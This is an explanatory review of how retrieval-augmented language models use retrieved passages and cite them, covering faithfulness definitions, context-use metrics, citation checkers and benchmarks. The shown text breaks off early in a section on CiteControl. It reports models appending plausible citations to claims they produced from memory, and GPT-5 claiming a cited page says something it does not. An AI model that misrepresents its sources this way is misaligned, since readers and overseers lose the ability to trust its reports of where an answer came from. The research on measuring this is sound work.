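# Context use and citation faithfulness in language models: why a model can read a source and still cite it wrongly

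## What it means to use a source and what it means to cite it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write new text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before the model writes, a search component fetches relevant documents, and the system adds them to the model's input. Developers adopted RAG because a model working alone sometimes invents facts and its knowledge is limited to its training data. Many RAG systems also cite the documents with small bracketed numbers so that readers can check the answer.

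A language model draws on some of the documents and, separately, prints citation numbers. Nothing in the way it works forces those numbers to match the documents it used.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany. The search component searches its collection, perhaps Wikipedia split into passages of about a hundred tokens, and returns the five passages that best match the question. The system numbers them and combines an instruction, the question and the passages into one long input. The model continues this input by writing that the capital of Germany is Berlin, followed by a 1 in brackets. *VeriCite* (2025), which proposes a method for more reliable citations, prints the instruction it uses, which tells the model to answer from the passages, ignore anything irrelevant in them, and "Cite at least one passage in each sentence."

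Without such an instruction, the output might contain no citation numbers. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, point out that standard RAG does not attribute its output to sources; developers have to add that. The *VeriCite* instruction also has the awkward effect of requiring a citation number even for a sentence that draws nothing from the passages.

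Such sentences occur because a model can also answer from what it learned in training. A model of any size has seen the capital of Germany named many times and could name it without the passages. This knowledge, stored in the model's numerical weights, is called its parametric memory. Context utilisation is the extent to which an answer depends on the supplied passages instead. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, describe the risk that a model answers from memory and appends a plausible, or even correct, citation to a document that played no part in the answer. A reader cannot detect this from the citation numbers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, sorted claims by origin and found that the four larger of their six models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory, within a few points of the rate for claims that came from the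 passages.

### Correct and faithful

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim. They call it faithful if the document also had a causal part in producing the claim. Written out, let *A* be the set of documents that the system retrieved, *s* a statement in the answer, and *c* the claim that underlies the statement. A citation that links *s* to a document *a* is faithful when three conditions hold:

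1. *a* belongs to *A*;
2. *a* supports *c*;
3. *a* causally affects *c*.

The difference between the statement *s* and the claim *c* matters because models often attach a citation to a single word. In one of their examples, the model writes that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world and attaches the citation to "tallest". The statement is just that word, while the claim is that emperor penguins are the tallest in the world, and a document could support only the claim. The preprint of the same work, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, already drew this distinction but then applied the second and third conditions to the statement. Read literally, that wording lets a document pass just because it contains the right word. The published version applies both conditions to the claim.

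The causal condition comes from research on explanations of model behaviour, where an explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output and merely plausible if it sounds right. Wallat and colleagues treat a citation that the model writes along with its answer as such an explanation. They admit that their definition is abstract and that no single test settles whether a citation meets it, so they add two testable consequences. First, if the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should write something different or reach the same statement another way, such as from a second document or its memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents to the input should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. They tested the second consequence by inserting words from an answer into other passages.

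The word "faithfulness" needs care because it has an older meaning. Wallat and colleagues note that earlier work uses "answer faithfulness" for the degree to which a cited document supports a statement, which they call correctness. Many RAG tools follow the older usage, and their faithfulness score measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer. A model that names Berlin from memory would get full marks on such a score if its input contained a passage about Berlin, even though it didn't use the passage.

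### The capital of Germany

Both versions of the paper use the Berlin question as the worked example. The model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites two documents. Document 1 begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and Document 2 begins "Berlin has the best night-life".

If the model took "Berlin" from document 1, citing document 1 is faithful. If it instead recalled "Berlin" from memory and then looked for a document that agreed, citing document 1 is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call such a citation post-rationalised. They suspect that this search is shallow, perhaps just matching tokens. That would explain a third case, in which the model cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" occurs there, making the citation both post-rationalised and wrong.

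The first two cases produce exactly the same output. In both, a reader who opens document 1 will find the claim there, and so will an entailment checker, a second model that tests whether a passage implies a claim. Telling the cases apart requires information about how the model arrived at the answer, which the answer does not contain.

A diagram in the paper adds two variants. In one, the retrieved documents state that Berlin is the capital and that Bonn no longer is, and the model cites a document that it used to reach the answer but that does not contain it. In the other, neither document mentions Berlin and one gives Bonn as the capital. The model still answers Berlin, so any citation it gives is incorrect.

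The definition gives an odd result for the first of these variants. The document helped cause the answer, so citing it honestly reports where the answer came from. But the citation does not count as faithful, because faithfulness here also requires the document to support the answer, which is the second condition. A citation to a passage that the model misread would fail for the same reason.

The causal condition is also harder to define than it appears in the story. If document 1 were deleted, the model would very likely still answer Berlin, so it is unclear whether document 1 contributed to the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, separate the effect of a passage's text from the effect of the knowledge in it. The two effects are the same when only the passage contains the knowledge, but when the model's weights contain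 it too, a passage that fully supports the answer can score near zero on any test that measures what changes when it is removed. Their example is a line of software documentation confirming that a command works in version 1 of the pandas library, which a model may well already know. In their view, a passage that contributes to a correct answer does so whether or not the model already knew the fact, and a good method should give it the same score in both cases.

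Abbas and colleagues instead count a claim as coming from memory if the model repeats the same value after an experimenter edits the passages to assert a different one. They concede that a model might use a passage and still repeat the original value after the edit. In the Berlin example, the two groups could examine the same model and document and disagree about whether the model used the document. More data would not resolve this, because they disagree about what "used" should mean when two sources are each sufficient. Any figure for how often models use their sources depends on which test the researchers chose.

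### Two ways to go wrong

Whatever the test, each retrieved passage ends up in one of four positions.

| | The answer cites it | The answer does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used it** | The number leads to the origin of the claim | Used but not properly cited |
| **The model did not use it** | Cited but not used | Retrieved and ignored, which does no harm |

A model can fail to cite a passage it used and cite one it didn't use in the same sentence. This happens if it takes the answer "Berlin" from passage 3 but cites passage 1. A correct answer still has a citation failure if its citations omit or misidentify the evidence for it.

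When a model uses a passage without citing it, the reader has no quick way to check the resulting statement. If the statement is true, the reader loses the time it takes to repeat the search. If it is false, the harm is greater, because the reader isn't pointed to the passage that would reveal the mistake. In their paper on *ContextCite*, a method for tracing statements to the parts of the input that produced them, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) describe a model that misreads a fact and writes something inaccurate. A search for passages that support the statement may find nothing, but a search for what caused it leads to the misread line, where the reader can see what went wrong. The missing citation also deprives the passage's writer of credit and a visit from the reader.

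When a system cites a passage it did not use, the reader can open the passage and will often find that it agrees with the claim. The reader then believes that the system got its answer there. The passage's writer gets credit for someone else's work, or blame for a claim the passage never made. In the third Berlin case, the writer of a piece on night-life is credited as a source on the seat of government.

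Discussion of what authors are owed has mostly concerned training data. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) consider schemes to pay writers whose work contributed to a model's output. They argue that such a scheme needs a complete and repeatable list of contributors, because leaving out a major one could have legal consequences. Their argument is about training texts, but it seems to apply to retrieved pages too, where the list of candidates is short.

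Some of a model's claims don't come from any passage, and it is not obvious what citation, if any, they should have. In the 2024 preprint, the model either cites itself or omits the citation. The 2025 version still allows omitting it and suggests listing "model memory" as a source. Both depart from earlier practice, which rewarded systems for adding citations to as many claims as possible.

The advice is hard to follow when a sentence has mixed origins. *CiteEval* (2025), a proposal for grading citations, gives the example of a sentence saying that a hub repeats everything it hears, whereas a switch is a more intelligent device that can direct traffic. The part about switches came from memory, and no retrieved source supports it. A citation at the end makes the whole sentence look supported, and readers do not always check. Without a citation, the part about hubs looks unsupported even though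 there is evidence for it. Splitting the sentence into its two claims would help, but few readers see answers laid out claim by claim.

### Is agreement enough?

Worledge and colleagues named two relations that a source can have to a statement. Corroborative attribution concerns whether the source supports the statement, either by using the same words, by saying something the statement fairly paraphrases, or by entailing it. Contributive attribution concerns whether the source caused the model to produce the statement, which is tested by checking what changes when the source is removed. For example, a model might answer that the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres. A source contributed to that answer if the model would have said "at least 3,000 kilometres" without it, but not if the model would have said 3,475,000 metres, because the content is the same.

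They defined contribution for training data, where removing a source means retraining the model without it. In an appendix, they extended the idea to documents in the input, where one can leave a document out and ask the model again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this second version, which takes far less computation.

Corroboration depends only on the source and the statement, so the same sources would corroborate a statement whichever model wrote it. A list of contributing sources applies only to the model that produced the statement. Citation correctness is another name for corroboration, while citation faithfulness requires that the same passage both corroborate the statement and contribute to the model's producing it.

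There is a reasonable case that a reader needs only corroboration. Worledge and colleagues classify question answering and fact checking as tasks that need corroboration alone. They use contribution for other tasks, such as paying authors, confirming that a person's data no longer influences a model, or finding the origin of a bias. Someone who asks a question wants a true answer and can check it against the cited source. One or two good sources are enough for this, whether the model got the sentence from them or from its training.

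Wallat and colleagues reply that citations are meant to let people judge an answer by the credibility of its source instead of trusting the model, and that this works only if the answer came from the source. Otherwise the trust is misplaced even when the citation is correct. They point to research in which misleading explanations raised people's trust, particularly when the output was hard to verify. They worry most about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a quick comparison of sentence and source may miss what matters. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, agree and call the citation marker "a promise about provenance". Abbas and colleagues go further and argue that a passage that agrees with a claim it did not produce lacks confirmatory power.

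A post-rationalised citation can still give the reader good evidence. If a reliable encyclopaedia names Berlin as Germany's capital, that supports the answer however the model reached it. But post-rationalisation can distort the selection of evidence. A model that settles on an answer first and then looks for agreement can cite the one passage that agrees and omit two that do not, so the reader never learns that the retrieved documents disagreed.

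Citing a source while answering from memory also makes spot checks less reliable. A reader who opens four citations, finds them sound and trusts the other thirty is assuming that the system reports what it reads. If it was answering from memory, the checks showed only that its memory matched the documents on those four points. It may not match on a fifth, for example because the fact changed after training ended.

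So the corroboration-only view holds up well for readers who open every source, and for short claims that a reader can confirm at a glance. It is weaker in other cases, but how much is unknown, because the argument from misplaced trust rests on an assumption about how people react to citations. Wallat and colleagues list that assumption as a limitation of their work and write that measuring the effect would take a user study.

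### How citations get into an answer

The chance of a mismatch depends partly on when the system picks the source. In their survey, Schreieder and colleagues found 126 works that rely on outside evidence. In 58% of them, the system retrieves documents and the model then writes from those. In 18%, the model writes first and the system looks for sources afterwards. In another 20%, the user supplies the documents, and in the remaining 4%, the model fetches evidence as it writes.

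The simplest arrangement is to add citations after the answer is written. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this with writing the answer and citations in one pass, and found a consistent trade-off between how much of an answer the citations cover and how often they are correct. Wallat and colleagues call citations added afterwards unfaithful by design. This is clearly true when the model wrote without any documents, because the cited document was never in its input and the first condition fails. When the model did have documents and a second search supplies the citations, the search may return a passage that the model used, but only by luck.

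Other systems choose their sources before writing. Command R+, which Cohere trained for RAG, predicts which retrieved documents are relevant and which of them it will cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them. But Wallat and colleagues found that in more than 500 of about 1,400 answers, the model cited fewer documents than it had picked out beforehand.

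In the remaining method, which the *VeriCite* instruction uses, the model writes the citation numbers as part of the answer. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations more likely to be faithful than those a system adds later, but not guaranteed to be. One reason for caution is that a language model writes from left to right, and the number normally comes after the claim. When the model chooses between 1 and 2, its input already includes the word "Berlin" from its own answer, along with every passage that contains that word.

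## How context use and citation quality are scored

The most direct way to measure context use is to change what the model reads and see how its output changes. A person or a second model can score citation quality without such an experiment by comparing each claim with the passage it cites.

### With the evidence and without it

The simplest experiment is to ask the model the same question twice, with and without the evidence in its input. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) did this for fact checking in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They collected 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, searched for evidence with Google and Bing, and paid people to mark whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient to decide. The resulting dataset, DRUID, contains 5,490 claim-evidence pairs.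 They asked two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, to label each claim True, False or None, with and without the evidence.

Their score uses probabilities, which reveal smaller shifts than a count of changed answers would. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it might write. Let *p₀* be the probability of a label such as "False" without the evidence and *p₁* its probability with the evidence. The change Δ in that label is:

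Δ = (*p₁* − *p₀*) / (1 − *p₀*) if the probability rose or stayed the same

Δ = (*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₀* if it fell

The division compares each change with the largest change that was possible. A model that already gives "False" 90% can gain only 10 points, so a gain of 5 counts as a half. The score for accumulated context usage (ACU) is the average over the three labels:

ACU = ⅓ × [ *D*(True) × Δ(True) + *D*(None) × Δ(None) + *D*(False) × Δ(False) ]

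Here *D* is +1 for the label the evidence favours and −1 for the other two. ACU ranges from −1 to 1. A negative value means the model moved away from the evidence, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion.

In an invented example, the evidence refutes a claim. Without the evidence, the model gives True 60%, None 10% and False 30%. With it, the figures are 15%, 5% and 80%. "False" gains 50 of a possible 70 points (0.71), "True" loses 45 of its 60 (0.75) and "None" loses 5 of its 10 (0.50). All three changes are in the direction the evidence supports, so ACU is the average of the three fractions, about 0.65.

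Earlier studies often measured any change in the model's probabilities, including changes unrelated to what the evidence said. ACU excludes those changes, but it still measures change, so a model that already gave the right label a probability near one scores about zero, however well it processed the evidence. Trinh and colleagues raised this problem for facts the model has already learned.

Hagström and colleagues ran the same test on CounterFact and ConflictQA, two synthetic datasets that much of the earlier research relied on. Their makers start from simple facts, such as a person's citizenship, and generate contexts that conflict with what a model has memorized. Both models followed supporting evidence much more in the synthetic datasets than in DRUID. With refuting evidence, ACU was often negative on the synthetic data but rarely on DRUID. Synthetic data therefore seem to exaggerate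 both how readily models follow supporting evidence and how strongly they resist refuting evidence.

The texts themselves are part of the reason. CounterFact's evidence is short and often repeats the claim word for word, while half of the evidence that search engines returned for DRUID takes no clear stance or doesn't settle the matter. DRUID's evidence also conflicts less often with what the model remembers. Llama's own answer contradicted 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 58% of it in DRUID. Features of a text such as its length, readability and similarity to the claim correlated only weakly with whether a model used it. Evidence from fact-checking sites had more effect, perhaps because such pages address the claim directly and confidently. The researchers tested only two models, which chose among three labels, and they say it is not fully clear that the results carry over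 to question answering.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim et al., 2025) widened the comparison to 11 models and seven techniques for changing how much a model relies on its context, including fine-tuning (further training), better prompts and adjustments to how the model chooses its next token. Its score is simpler than ACU. Some relevant passages are correct, and others contain an answer that conflicts with the model's memory. In both cases, the model gets 1 for giving the answer that the passage supports. If the passage is irrelevant, the model gets 1 for repeating the answer it gave without a passage.

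Three of the techniques brought every model close to a perfect score on the conflicting passages in CounterFact. They produced no comparable gains on DRUID or on Natural Questions, a set of questions paired with Wikipedia passages, so testing only on CounterFact would have overstated how well the techniques work.

The benchmark also showed that techniques that made models follow relevant passages tended to make them follow irrelevant ones too. On the two realistic datasets, the average gain over all passage types was close to zero. On Natural Questions, for example, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74% on relevant passages and 46% on irrelevant ones, while a smaller Qwen model that checked relevance and faithfulness in separate steps scored 59% and 73%. A single score for "context use" hides this trade-off, and a high score may come from a model that follows passages whether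 or not they are relevant.

When a passage is correct, CUB gives a score of 1 both to a model that uses it and to a model that ignores it and answers from memory. The second case is likely to be common in CounterFact, because the researchers chose facts for the correct passages that were already in a model's memory. Only the conflicting passages can distinguish the two cases.

### Comparing the answer with the passages

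Asking everything twice doubles the computation, and ACU also needs access to the model's probabilities. Many evaluation tools, including the widely cited *RAGChecker* (2024), instead compare the finished answer with the retrieved text. According to *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025), RAGChecker uses a language model to split the system's answer and a reference answer into small claims, then checks which claims imply which. Precision is the share of the system's claims that the reference answer supports, and recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that the system covers. The developers found that their scores correlated strongly with human ratings.

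RAGChecker's context utilisation score also applies this kind of claim matching to the retrieved text. In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) describe it as the overlap in meaning between the retrieved knowledge and the answer. They object that overlap doesn't show that the model relied on the retrieved text, since it may produce the same claims from its parametric memory.

Another benchmark, RAGBench, divides the scoring differently. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAGBench's utilisation score measures how much of the retrieved context the model uses, its adherence score measures whether the answer stays true to that context, and its completeness score measures how much of the relevant information the answer includes. Low utilisation is not always a fault. If someone asks for a date that appears in one line of five long passages, an answer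 that gives only that line adheres fully to the context while using very little of it.

If a model could not have already known the answer, an overlap score is evidence that it used the context. Itai and colleagues therefore wrote their 114 questions about invented companies, products and people, and checked that a model couldn't answer them from training alone. No model they tested got more than 90% right. However, the text is artificial, and given the DRUID results, such figures may not fully carry over to ordinary web pages.

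### Removing one claim at a time

Shomee and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't treat overlap as use. They extract the separate claims from the retrieved documents, remove one claim from the input, and measure how much less confident a model becomes in the answer. If *a* is the answer, *q* the question, *C* the full set of claims and *cᵢ* the claim they remove, its contribution is:

Δᵢ = *f*(*a* | *q*, *C*) − *f*(*a* | *q*, *C* without *cᵢ*)

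The confidence *f* is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which keeps long answers from looking less certain simply because they contain more tokens. Dividing Δᵢ by the confidence with all claims present gives the relative drop in confidence, and the context utilisation score is the average of these drops over all claims. A negative Δᵢ means the model became more confident when the claim was removed, so the claim was probably a distraction. The method is related to the leave-one-out tests that other researchers use to find the passage a statement came from.

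Shomee and colleagues applied the score to 1,412 questions about natural hazards and infrastructure, such as how drought affects power supplies. Removing a claim lowered confidence by 1.3% to 1.7% on average, though the per-answer scores ranged from a drop of nearly 10% to a gain of about 9%. They interpret the small averages as a sign that the answers draw on many claims. The same figures would appear if several claims repeated one another or if the model could have produced most of the answer without them, and the score can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

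A more serious difficulty is that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which wrote the answers, don't provide the token probabilities that the formula needs. Shomee and colleagues therefore fed the finished answers to smaller open models and measured those models' confidence. This measures how much a small model's confidence in another model's answer depends on each claim, which is at best indirect evidence of what GPT-4o used. The choice of small model also matters, because two of the five candidates gave such erratic confidence values that the researchers left them out of the main results.

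Human ratings are a weak standard for checking the automatic score. When two annotators rated how well the same answer used its context, their ratings correlated at only 0.35. The automatic score correlated with the human ratings at 0.43. Shomee and colleagues call that reasonable, and it is probably as much as one can expect when the annotators agree so little.

### Four conditions instead of two

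Comparing answers with and without evidence shows how much the evidence helped, but not how much it could have helped. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, adds what is missing by putting each question to the model under four conditions. The model gets the question alone, the full set of documents, a few passages that a search selects from those documents, or only the passages that annotators have marked as containing the answer, the ideal evidence. Xia scores each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one and computes the share of the possible benefit that the model recovered:

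share recovered = (score in this condition − score with no evidence) / (score with ideal evidence − score with no evidence)

Xia illustrates the need for a no-document baseline with two systems that both score 0.60 when they have documents, so ordinary accuracy rates them equally. Without documents, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. If both could reach 0.90 with ideal evidence (a figure added here for illustration), the first gained 63% of the possible benefit from documents and the second gained 25%.

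Xia tested five open models with between 8 and 24 billion parameters on one synthetic set of questions and two sets that require combining facts from several articles. These are the answer scores for one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B:

| Questions | No evidence | All documents | Retrieved passages | Ideal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
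| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.77 |

On the synthetic questions, all five models did far better with a few retrieved passages than with the whole collection, so their main difficulty was finding the evidence in a long text. They did better with the whole collection on the two realistic sets, where a keyword search that returned three chunks of text often missed part of what the question needed. When Xia used stronger searches that returned 16 chunks, the gap narrowed, and for one model on 2WikiMultiHopQA it almost closed. A poor answer in a RAG system can therefore come from the search or from the model's reading, and the four conditions help show which.

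Reading failures can be severe. In a larger synthetic test, Qwen2.5-14B recovered nearly all of the possible benefit with 4,000-token documents but only 16% with 32,000-token documents. At the longer length, it recovered almost nothing unless the evidence was in the last fifth of the text. When the evidence was in a few short passages, the model recovered the full benefit at every length.

Surrounding text sometimes helps, so a model can score higher than it does with ideal evidence alone, as the synthetic row of the table shows. The formula also fails when ideal evidence brings no improvement over no evidence. In the smaller HotpotQA test, this happened for eight to ten of the 38 groups of questions, depending on the model, and Xia had to leave those groups out of the calculation. Models also scored 0.24 to 0.35 on HotpotQA with no evidence, so memory or guesswork could account for a good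 part of what looks like reading. The protocol describes groups of questions, so it can't show which passage, if any, produced a particular answer, and Xia doesn't claim that it can.

Xia's models also had to list the passages that supported their answers, and Xia compared those lists with the annotators' choices. A model could list the right passages and still answer wrongly. Checking the lists this way requires someone to mark the right passages in advance, and most citation scores are calculated without such annotations.

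### Citation recall and precision

Most citation scores are based on a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), proposed by Hannah Rashkin and colleagues. A claim meets the standard if a reader could truthfully put "according to this source" in front of it. The source may be mistaken, since the test concerns only what the source says. Having people apply the standard is slow and expensive, so researchers trained entailment checkers to do it instead.

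*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) used this idea to build ALCE, the first benchmark for automatically evaluating text with citations.

1. Split the answer into statements, usually sentences, and note which passages each one cites.
2. Join the passages that a statement cites and ask the checker whether the joined text implies the statement. The statement scores 1 if it does, and 0 if it doesn't or if there is no citation. The average over all statements is the citation recall.
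3. Then score each citation. If its statement failed step 2, the citation scores 0.
4. If its statement passed, the citation scores 1 unless it is superfluous. It is superfluous if its passage does not imply the statement alone and the other cited passages imply it without its help. The average over all citations is the citation precision.

When a statement has several citations, two passages that each state the whole fact both count as good citations. Two passages that each supply half of the fact also both count, because removing either one leaves the statement only partly supported. If one cited passage states the fact and another is only related to the subject, the second counts against precision. A passage that supports half of a statement gets no credit on either score if nothing is cited for the other half.

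Step 4 and the removal test in *SCORE* both remove a piece of text and check for a difference, but ALCE removes the passage from the checker's input after the answer is complete. The model never generates an answer without the passage, so the step can identify which passages a reader needs to verify the statement but not which ones the model used.

Answer correctness is scored separately from citation quality. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) explains how the method depends on the type of question. For ambiguous factual questions, the score is the share of the correct short answers that appear in the response. For questions that call for a list, it is based on exact matches with a reference list. For open-ended questions, a language model breaks a reference answer into smaller claims, and an entailment checker decides whether the response contains them. An answer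 can therefore be correct but get a low citation score, or get a high one by faithfully citing irrelevant facts.

ALCE dates from 2023, and researchers still use it. Schreieder and colleagues found nine studies in their survey that reused it as a benchmark. Only one other benchmark in their collection had been reused, and only twice. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) shows the usual practice, in which an 11-billion-parameter entailment checker called TRUE judges the citations. The judgements are summarised as the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so the score depends entirely on the checker being right.

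### How reliable the checkers are

Human evaluation confirmed that ALCE's automatic scores work. But an automatic checker can pass such a test overall and still do badly on particular kinds of citation, such as those that support only part of a statement. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a statement that the most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, which lies in the Southern Ocean off the coast of Tasmania. The cited page confirms the humidity but not the location.

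Zhang and colleagues compared seven automatic measures with human labels on 12,681 pairs of a statement and a citation. Annotators judged that 6,616 of the citations gave full support, 1,445 partial support and 4,620 none. No measure came first in every test, but AutoAIS, an entailment checker of the same type and size as the one ALCE uses, was the best on average at distinguishing the levels of support. Its AUROC, which measures how well a score separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect), was 0.93 for full support against none, 0.82 for full against partial, and 0.74 for partial against none. AutoAIS therefore separates partial support from the other levels less reliably than it separates full support from none, yet a yes-or-no score has to count each partially supporting citation as either supporting or not. About 11% of the pairs had partial support, which is enough to change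 the order of two systems with similar scores.

Researchers know less about how checkers handle claims that need several passages together. Zhang and colleagues judged each citation separately, so their figures don't cover the case in which a second page supplies the island's location. ALCE joins the passages, which in principle allows for this case. But *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* acknowledges that the benchmark leaves out questions that require several steps of reasoning. Most checkers also accept only short texts. Zhang and colleagues had to cut web pages into pieces of at most 150 words, because most of their measures accepted no more than 512.

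The support for a claim can be scattered even within one document. In *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a sentence saying that "the reef" became a World Heritage Site in 1981. Only an earlier sentence identifies it as the Great Barrier Reef, so a checker given the later sentence alone cannot confirm which reef it means. In half of the 800 examples they annotated, a reader needed more than one piece of text to verify the answer. They chose their examples partly to include such cases, so the proportion in ordinary use may be lower. For claims like these, low citation recall could reflect errors by the checker as much as by the model.

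Many evaluators now ask a general language model to judge citations instead of using a small, specialised checker. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested how well this works in law, where a citation often names the exact page of a court opinion. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and made some of them wrong, either by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number. Verma then gave 14 model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the legal passage and the text of the cited page, and asked whether the page supported the point.

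The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions (56% for GPT-5) and 52% to 83% in briefs (77% for GPT-5). In one citation, the correct page set out the rule that a court must analyse statements in context, but Verma substituted a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something about context that appears nowhere on it. It gave similar justifications for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a citation that included a direct quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time, which a plain text search would have revealed.

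Verma concludes that the models mistook a shared topic for support. A stricter prompt, which told them to look for the quoted words and judge the specific page, raised GPT-5's detection rate on court opinions from 56% to 69%, but also raised the share of sound citations it rejected from 12% to 17%. The other models showed the same tradeoff to varying degrees. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better with extended reasoning but still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions.

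Some of these misses may not be errors. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the substituted pages may support the point. Legal arguments also rely on analogy, which makes support harder to judge than it is for a date or a place, and stronger models have appeared since. But the weakness matters for RAG in general, because RAG systems search for passages on the topic of the question. When they cite the wrong passage, it will usually be on topic, and Verma's judges tended to accept such passages.

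An overall score can also be close to correct when the individual verdicts are unreliable. Suppose 10 of 100 citations are to the wrong page. At its original rates on court opinions, GPT-5 would flag five or six of the bad citations and about 10 of the 90 good ones. It would report that 84% of the citations are sound, close to the true 90%, but most of the citations it flagged would be fine and nearly half of the bad ones would pass.

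### One answer, several scores

An invented example shows how the scores relate. A user asks about the Orrin Bridge, and the system retrieves four passages. The model writes that the bridge opened in 1931, is 412 metres long, was designed by the engineer Ida Moen, and closed for repairs in 2019. All four claims come from the passages. The citations for the year and the length are correct, but the citation for the engineer is to a passage about the bridge's design that doesn't mention her, and the claim about the repairs has no citation.

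Context use is 4/4 because every claim came from the passages. Citation recall is 2/4 because only the claims about the year and the length cite passages that support them. Citation precision is 2/3 because two of the three citations support their claims. Anyone who saw only the citation scores might wrongly conclude that the model had made up half of the answer. The scores also depend on a competent checker. A checker that accepted the design passage because it is about the right bridge would report a recall of 3/4 and a precision of 3/3.

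Suppose that all four claims have correct citations, but the model produced the opening year from its training and did not use the passage it cites. Citation recall and precision are both 4/4, but faithfulness is 3/4. A score based on support cannot detect this, even with a perfect checker, because the cited passage does give the year. An overlap score would also be 4/4. Removing the passages would show that the model can produce "1931" without them, but the result would be the same if the model had used both its training and the passage.

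The table sets out which of these failures each score can reveal, together with the case of a model that ignores a relevant passage.

| Score | Missing or wrong citation | Relevant passage ignored | Correct citation for a claim from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACU and the CUB score | No | Yes, unless memory gives the same answer | No |
| Overlap scores in RAGChecker and RAGBench | No | Only if its content is absent from the answer | No |
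| SCORE's claim removal | No | Unclear, since repeated evidence also gives a small drop | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Xia's four conditions | Only where annotators have marked the right passages | Yes, for groups of questions | No, though a high score without evidence is a warning |
| Citation recall and precision | Yes, if the checker is right | No | No |

Using several of these scores together would distinguish bad reading from bad citing in most cases, but it would not fill in the last column. To do that, an experimenter has to change the cited passage, for instance by replacing 1931 with 1934, and see which year the model writes.

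## Correct answers with missing or wrong citations: tests where the evidence is known

ALCE's scoring method penalizes a statement if the passages it cites don't support it, whether the model cited the wrong passage or wrote something false that no passage supports. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) introduces a benchmark, CiteControl, to distinguish these two cases. For each question, the correct answer and the documents needed to reach it are already known. The benchmark can therefore check citations against a list of those documents instead of relying on an entailment checker, whose accuracy can fall to about 50% in complex cases.

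### One coup and three outcomes

One example is a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The model receives several documents from a web search. Document 2 states that Kinshasa is the capital, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both documents to check the answer.

- If the model answers "1960", no combination of the documents supports it, so no citation could be right. Buchmann and Gurevych call this response failure.
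- If it answers "28 March 2004" and cites documents 2 and 4, the citation succeeds.
- If it gives the same date but cites document 3 instead of document 2, that is a citation failure.

Their main score, filtered recall, covers only the questions that a model answered correctly. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers must match exactly, while a short written answer counts as correct if its word-overlap score with the reference answer is above 0.7. For each of these questions, let *E* be the set of documents the answer requires and *Cₖ* the first *k* documents the model cites, where *k* is one more than the number of documents in *E*:

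filtered recall = average of (number of documents in both *Cₖ* and *E*) / (number of documents in *E*)

The coup question requires two documents, so *k* is 3. Citing document 4 alone or documents 3 and 4 scores 0.5. Citing documents 2 and 4 scores 1, and adding document 3 doesn't lower the score, because the limit allows one unnecessary citation. Without a limit, a model could score 1 by citing every document. The answer "1960" gets no score.

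On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several documents, excluding the questions that Qwen3-32B answered wrongly raised its citation recall from 62.5 to 76.1. Nearly 14 points of what looked like poor citing therefore came from wrong answers.

The drawback is that each model is scored on a different set of questions. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered only 1.1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly (about 27), so its score of 50.0 means little. Weak models also tend to be scored on the questions that were easy for them, which probably raises their scores.

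### What 18 models cited

CiteControl draws on four datasets. Buchmann and Gurevych gave the models about 20 documents with each question, most of them irrelevant.

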